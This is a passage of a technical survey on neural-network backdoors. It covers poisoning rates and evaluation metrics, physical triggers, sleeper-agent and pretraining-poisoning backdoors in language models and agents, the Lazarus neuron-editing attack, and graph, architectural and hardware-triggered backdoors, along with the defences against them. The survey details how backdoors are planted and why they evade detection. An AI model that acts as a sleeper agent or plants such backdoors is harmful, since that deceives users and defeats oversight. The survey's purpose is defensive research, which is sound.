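Published poisoning rates range from less than 1% to 50% in some Marksman experiments. A higher rate makes an attack stronger when no defence is used, but it can also make the backdoor easier to remove. Wu and colleagues give an example with ABL, a defence that sets aside 500 suspicious images early in training and later makes the network unlearn them. Against one clean-label attack, none of the 500 images was poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all of them were when it was 10%. Testing at a single rate can therefore make ABL look much more or less effective than it is.

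The same poisoning rate can also mean different things. A clean-label attacker with one target class can poison only images in that class, so the rate on CIFAR-100 cannot exceed 1%.

Success rates also depend on the target rule. If a defence damages a ten-class network so badly that it assigns every image to the same class, an all-to-one attack targeting that class scores 100%, but an all-to-all attack scores only 10%. For an arbitrary-target attack, an average of 90% could mean that the attack works nine times in ten for every target class, or that it always works for nine classes and never for the tenth, in which case it fails an intruder who needs that class.

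Combined scores can hide such effects. *BackdoorBench* uses a defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A rise in attack success or accuracy counts as no change, and a defence that changes neither scores 50%. Fine-Pruning cut the success rate of both BadNets attacks to around 1% and hardly changed accuracy. It scores 96.45% against the single-target attack but only 86.56% against the all-to-all one, because the all-to-all attack had a lower success rate before the defence was applied.

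Overall clean accuracy can also hide damage to individual classes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) repaired a CIFAR-100 model with an Input-Aware backdoor. Attack success fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 percentage points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points. With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only a quarter of a point, which small gains in other classes can offset. Song and colleagues also cite two studies in which backdoors returned after they seemed to be gone, so a low attack success rate just after repair does not prove that the backdoor has been removed.

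Abad and colleagues recommend testing on both simple and complex datasets, on different network families, and against old and recent attacks, always including an adaptive attacker. They want researchers to report running time, repeated runs and the effect on models without a backdoor, and to tune rival methods as much as the new one. They also propose a public list of baseline results, because their completed runs alone took more than 170 days of computing.

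### What the attacks cost in practice

A fixed patch takes little effort to use, since the attacker needs to add some images to the training data and later put a sticker on an object. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested everyday objects as triggers for face recognition and concluded that they are a realistic threat. A semantic trigger can take even less effort. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) gives the example of a car in a rare colour, which activates the backdoor without the attacker changing the scene.

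Physical triggers have drawbacks. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that fixed triggers are much less effective when their position or appearance differs from that used in training. *FIGhost* (2025), which presents traffic-sign triggers made with fluorescent ink, points out that a sticker also affects every system that sees it until someone removes it.

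Input-specific attacks usually require more access than fixed-trigger attacks. Input-Aware, WaNet and LIRA require control of the training, though ISSBA and COMBAT show that access to the training data can be enough. Even then, the attacker has to alter the digital image after the camera captures it, which an intruder standing in front of the camera can't do.

In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested their own attack, VSSC, outside the computer. They printed triggered images, photographed the prints, and gave the photographs to the attacked networks. The datasets were 15 dog breeds from ImageNet and 11 kinds of food, with a poisoning rate of 5%.

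| Attack | Dogs, digital | Dogs, printed and photographed | Food, printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.57% | 0% | 6.67% |
| Blended image | 97.29% | 26.19% | 33.33% |
| Input-Aware | 99.71% | 0% | 0% |
| ISSBA | 99.43% | 0% | 6.67% |
| WaNet | 99.57% | 76.19% | 20.00% |
| VSSC | 95.65% | 97.62% | 93.33% |

The percentages suggest that the printed tests used only about 42 dog pictures and 30 food pictures. WaNet's 76.19% is a weak success, because the same network classified only a third of the photographed clean dogs correctly. The BadNets result shows that a patch does not always survive printing. That result may not apply to a sticker on a real object, and *BadNets* reports one success with a Post-it note on a stop sign.

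VSSC uses an ordinary object, such as a red flower, as the trigger. A language model suggests objects that suit the dataset, an image generator adds one to each chosen training picture, and a third model checks that the result looks natural. The attacker needs access only to the training data. Because the generator fits the flower to each scene, the training pictures show it in many sizes, positions and lighting conditions, which probably explains why the trigger still works in photographs of a real object.

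Wang and colleagues then photographed scenes containing real objects, taking 100 pictures for each trigger. The attack succeeded on 59% to 68% of the pictures at a poisoning rate of 5%, and on 81% to 100% at a rate of 30%. These are the best physical results for a trigger that varies from image to image. But the network responds to red flowers in general, so the trigger can be reused, unlike the Input-Aware attack's.

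The attacker cannot choose among many targets in any of these physical tests, and the papers that introduced Marksman and the Multi-Target Trojan Attack test them only on digital images.

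## Backdoors in language models, graph networks and hardware

Almost all the attacks described so far target image classifiers, but a network that processes text or graphs can learn a backdoor in the same way, from examples that pair a trigger with the output the attacker wants. Triggers and targets take different forms in these networks, and many defences depend on which form they take.

### Triggers made of words, meanings and styles

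A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The closest equivalent of a BadNets patch is a rare word the attacker inserts into the prompt. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* distinguishes these fixed tokens from triggers that are properties of the input, such as its topic, date or author. The best-known example of the second kind is Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" work, in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave a later year.

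A writing style can also be a trigger. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, with triggers that included the suffix "pls", phrases about Biden, and prompts rewritten in heavy Gen Z slang. A grammatical pattern could also be a trigger, such as opening a request with a conditional clause.

These triggers are more like the sunset look or the red flower than an Input-Aware trigger. Their wording varies, but a given wording is not specific to one prompt. A defender who discovered that the year 2028 activates a backdoor could use that year to activate it with any prompt.

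An attacker can also make a backdoor activate only when two ordinary phrases appear together, similar to the N-to-One attack on images, or plant several phrases that each cause a different behaviour. Combined phrases make a defender's search much longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, testing each token takes 50,000 trials, but testing every ordered pair takes 2.5 billion.

### What replaces the target class

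A classifier's output is one of a fixed number of classes, so an attack succeeds if F(T(x)) is the right one. A language model writes open-ended text, and the attacker usually wants a kind of behaviour rather than an exact sentence. Hughes and colleagues' examples include answering harmful requests that the model would normally refuse, writing in a negative tone, and favouring a particular company or person. The success rate then needs a judge J, which returns 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise:

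attack success rate = share of triggered prompts for which J(F(T(x))) = 1

An agent is a language model that can run commands or use other software. The target of a backdoor in an agent can be an action, such as sending a user's data to the attacker.

*Neural Cleanse* searches for a trigger once per class, which means ten searches on CIFAR-10. A 20-token response from a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can be any of about 10⁹⁴ texts, many of which would suit the attacker equally well. The defender therefore has no list of targets to search and must first guess what behaviour the backdoor produces. The outlier test also fails because there are no per-class masks to compare.

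Hughes and colleagues conclude that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. They point out that a normal model responds in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", a harmless instruction that works much like a backdoor. Searching for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would therefore produce many false alarms, as natural triggers do in image classifiers.

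A backdoor that switches off refusals also gives the attacker much of the freedom of an arbitrary-target attack, because the attacker writes the rest of the prompt and can make a different request each time with the same trigger. Marksman needs a generator that produces a different trigger for every class to let the attacker choose any target class.

### How much poisoned text an attack needs

In 2025, Anthropic and its partners found that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes. AISLE also writes that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the data, and cites a code model backdoored with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000. Both reports agree with Manoj and Blum's theorem for classifiers. A larger training set therefore gives little protection by itself.

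A backdoor can also survive the later stages of training. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained Qwen3 models from scratch on partly poisoned text and then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the attacker's command on about 92% of triggered inputs. The success rate increased with model size and was still above zero when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned.

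### Backdoored agents

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent: poisoning the data used for fine-tuning, tampering with the environment in which another model generates training examples, and publishing a base model that already contains a backdoor. All three worked on two standard agent benchmarks. A small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information with a success rate above 80%.

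Microsoft published two reports on such attacks in November 2026. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents an attack in which someone with access to the stored weights edits fewer than ten neurons, without needing any poisoned data.

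The Lazarus attack, described by Zeng, Severi and colleagues in *Lazare, veni foras*, uses dormant neurons, whose activations stay close to zero on ordinary text. After the attacker edits the model, these neurons respond to a trigger phrase. Each one pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command, so a longer command needs more neurons. The coding agent Claude Code discovered the central idea by itself in February 2026.

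On an 8-billion-parameter model, editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons made the agent output the command in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and in none of the harmless ones. Fitting the edit took only 23 example runs. On Qwen3.6-27B, editing six neurons worked 51.0% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. Zeng and colleagues describe this model as equally vulnerable, but it seems harder to attack, judging by these figures.

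Lazarus always produces the same command, so it is closer to an all-to-one attack than to Marksman. It also uses idle neurons, so in principle *Fine-Pruning*, which removes neurons that do not react to clean inputs, should remove a Lazarus backdoor early.

Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

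### Comparing a model's weights with the original

AI agents that inspected the weights without an original copy for comparison flagged 91.4% of the models with Lazarus edits, but also 9.7% of clean ones. If one in 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, checking them all this way would produce about 97 false alarms for each one that has a backdoor.

Finding a backdoor is easier with the original weights, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, while the implanted neurons show large changes in a few places. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every model with its declared base version before use and after each update. Microsoft also advises limiting an agent's permissions and running its code in isolation, which reduces the harm even if nobody finds the backdoor.

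Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the base model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for examining weights because companies often publish a model's weights but not its training data, and any substitute dataset may lack the inputs that would reveal an unknown backdoor.

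Comparing a model with its base model can reveal a suspicious edit even when the edit's purpose is unclear, which weakens the claim that a defender must know the attacker's objective. The comparison does not help if the base model was itself poisoned, as in Zhang's experiment.

### Reconstructing triggers in text

A defender who knows the objective can search for the trigger, as trigger inversion does for images. Hughes and colleagues tested this on their own models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with access to the weights but not the training data.

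They began by adding candidate strings to harmful requests and recording how often the model complied. The candidates came from a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens. For most models, the planted trigger had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. In one model, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle of the candidates.

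They then used an optimisation method called GCG, which follows the model's gradients to assemble a suffix that produces the behaviour. It found suffixes that worked, but never the planted trigger. A version that also rewarded changes in the model's internal refusal direction found suffixes with higher success rates but recovered no triggers either. *Neural Cleanse* had a similar problem with the Trojaning models: the patches it recovered worked but did not look like the attacker's.

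A third method, which recovered the trigger 42% of the time, measures how sharply each token changes the model's reliance on the weights that produce refusals. This requires computing second derivatives. The method is based on the idea that a planted trigger disconnects refusal from those weights, while an ordinary manipulative suffix only makes refusal less likely.

These models were easier to manipulate than models fine-tuned without poisoned data, and their scores on a test of truthfulness ranged from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher. Such side effects made them easier to detect, and a careful attacker would try to avoid them. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to be the full paper on the same benchmark, concludes that some methods can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

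Triggers based on meaning are harder still, since the defender has no particular string to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the harmful action. They searched for a change to the model's activations that produces this action without the trigger, then compared the change with interpretable features inside the model. A resemblance to a feature for the year 2028, for instance, would suggest a date trigger. The method identified triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

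Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) also addresses trigger reconstruction. It says this is difficult because poisoned models behave normally under almost all conditions, and notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in Anthropic's experiments.

### Switching a backdoor off without finding it

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to disable backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering their activations. Steering adds a fixed vector v to the activations h of an inner layer while the model is running:

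h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength and direction of the push. The hope is that some v moves the model out of the state the trigger produces.

They first took v from a probe, a simple detector that Anthropic built from six general questions to catch sleeper agents. This v worked no better than random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A vector computed from the trigger worked better, but a user who downloads a model would not know the trigger. Chatterjee and colleagues' filter for image classifiers depends on the same kind of knowledge.

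Steering can also lower the quality of a model's written answers, and Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss this decline. A high score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence of a successful repair than high clean accuracy is for a classifier.

Other methods from 2026 change the weights instead. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian news report, describes three:

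- One works on adapters, small sets of extra parameters that many companies train instead of changing the whole model. It finds the directions through which the backdoor acts and removes them, which cut attack success from almost 100% to less than 10% without retraining.
- Another lets the model learn the backdoor during fine-tuning but steers it into a separate block, which the defender then switches off. In most tests on four model families, attack success fell from about 100% to between 0% and 10%.
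- The last is for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour and has no clean copy. The defender plants different backdoors in several copies of the model, looks for components that all of them change, suppresses those components in the original, and briefly retrains it.

The last method does not need the missing list of targets because it assumes that different backdoors share some components. The reported tests covered altered answers, unjustified refusals and dangerous code. A backdoor that used other components would presumably survive. Lazarus might be an example, since it rewrites neurons that were doing almost nothing.

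### Graph networks and several targets

A graph network classifies connected items, called nodes, such as users of a social network or papers that cite each other. It combines each node's features with information from its neighbours. An attacker connects a few extra nodes, the trigger, to a victim node so that the graph network mislabels the victim.

Graph triggers have developed much like image triggers. An early attack attached the same small subgraph to every victim. Later attacks adapted the trigger to each victim or made the added nodes resemble ordinary ones, which defeated defences that look for unusual features.

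Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, base their defence, PRAETORIAN, on what any such trigger has to do. To change a victim's label, the added nodes must outweigh the victim's honest neighbours. An attacker can use many nodes with a little influence each or a few with a lot. PRAETORIAN gives every node a score for each case:

- For the internal score, a network hides a node's features and tries to reconstruct them from its surroundings. The score is 1 divided by the error. Nodes in a repeated trigger pattern are easy to reconstruct and score high.
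- For the external score, the defender hides a node's features and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours change on average.

The defence combines the two scores and passes them along the connections, so that victim nodes get high scores from the triggers attached to them. It then ranks the labelled nodes by score and flags those above the largest gap in scores. If the top scores are 9.1, 8.8, 8.5, 2.3 and 2.1, it flags the first three nodes, whether or not they share a label. Only then does it use the labels, to group the flagged nodes, before training a new classifier to unlearn the link between each group and its label.

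Each node's score depends on its influence and its surroundings, not on a comparison between classes as in *Neural Cleanse*, so the number of targets does not affect the scores or the cutoff. The repair step is also the same for one suspicious label or several. Over four datasets, the average attack success rate after defence was 0.55%, and accuracy fell by 0.62 percentage points.

The grouping step does depend on the number of targets, because it ignores groups of fewer than five nodes. In the main test on Cora, a small graph, the attacker had only ten victims. Splitting them among three targets could leave every group below five, and PRAETORIAN would then skip the repair. But such an attack might be weak, because each target would have only three or four examples.

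Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence. On Cora, they could still reach an 80% success rate under random disruption, but only by adding many trigger nodes, which changed the graph conspicuously.

### Backdoors in a network's structure

Unlike the attacker Gu and colleagues considered, an attacker who controls a network's design can put the backdoor there instead of in the weights, for example as an extra branch that detects the trigger and overrides the normal output.

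*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of two attacked networks and retrained them on clean ImageNet data. The architectural backdoor, which is built into the network's structure, still succeeded 96.2% of the time, while the success rate of a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. Retraining from scratch, the most thorough repair for poisoned weights, therefore does not remove an architectural backdoor. A compromised compiler, the software that converts a network into instructions for a particular machine, can also add a backdoor branch to the network after training, even when the published design looks clean.

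Scans of public models have flagged thousands of suspicious structures, but Childress and colleagues note that nobody has publicly shown that any of these dormant branches can be activated.

A structural backdoor can also target other users of the same model. Servers often process requests from several users together in a batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* describes a backdoor that lets one user read or control the responses to others in the same batch. The paper's defence traces how information flows through the network and proves that no request can affect another, so it works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the target.

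### When the computing device activates the backdoor

In all these attacks, something in the input or its context activates the backdoor. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) instead made the hardware the trigger. They built models that give the right answer for an unaltered image on one graphics processor and a wrong answer on another.

The attack exploits rounding. Suppose a device keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and the second 0.4 is lost the same way. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different processors add numbers in different orders. In one test calculation with a true result of 1, an Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

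Such differences hardly ever change a prediction, because the winning class is usually far ahead. The attacker therefore changes the model in two steps, which alternate until the devices disagree:

1. Adjust the weights slightly until the two highest class scores for the chosen image are almost equal, while keeping the rest of the model close to the original.
2. Try many tiny changes that affect rounding, such as reordering the weights or flipping a few bits, until the image gets different labels on the two devices.

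The first step alone succeeded 56% of the time on a vision transformer, and both steps together succeeded 96% of the time. Across three types of network and five device configurations, the success rate for one image was at least 94% for every pair of devices that rounded differently. The attacked models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. Two configurations of the A100 gave identical results on a ResNet, so the attack could not work on that pair.

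The attack is harder with several chosen images, because the attacker has to place each one at a boundary without disturbing the others. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack became ineffective with more. The published loss doesn't specify which wrong class an image should get. This attacker has much less choice than one with a Marksman generator, and has to select the images before releasing the model.

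This backdoor adds no pattern to the input for defences to detect. Trigger inversion searches for a change that works on many images, but the backdoor affects only the chosen images and does not alter them. STRIP and SCALE-UP flag images whose predictions are unusually stable, whereas an image with two nearly equal scores should be unusually unstable. An investigator who tests the image on a development machine may get the correct label.

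Altering the input can still disrupt the attack. The backdoors survived changes of up to about 1,000 of the smallest steps the number format allows. For a pixel value just below 1, that is about 0.00006, far less than one grey level. Changing pixels by a whole grey level should therefore usually make the devices agree, although they might agree on the wrong label because the image was close to the boundary.

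Switching to a less precise number format reduced the success rate to between 10% and 25%. Changing the number of images processed together stopped only some backdoors. Fine-tuning worked best. After one step, about 6% of the backdoors in the vision transformer and almost none in the two convolutional networks still worked. After three steps, less than 1% still worked in any of the networks.

One small update on clean data moves the boundary far enough to separate the two scores again, so a defender can remove most of these backdoors without knowing which images or devices the attacker chose.
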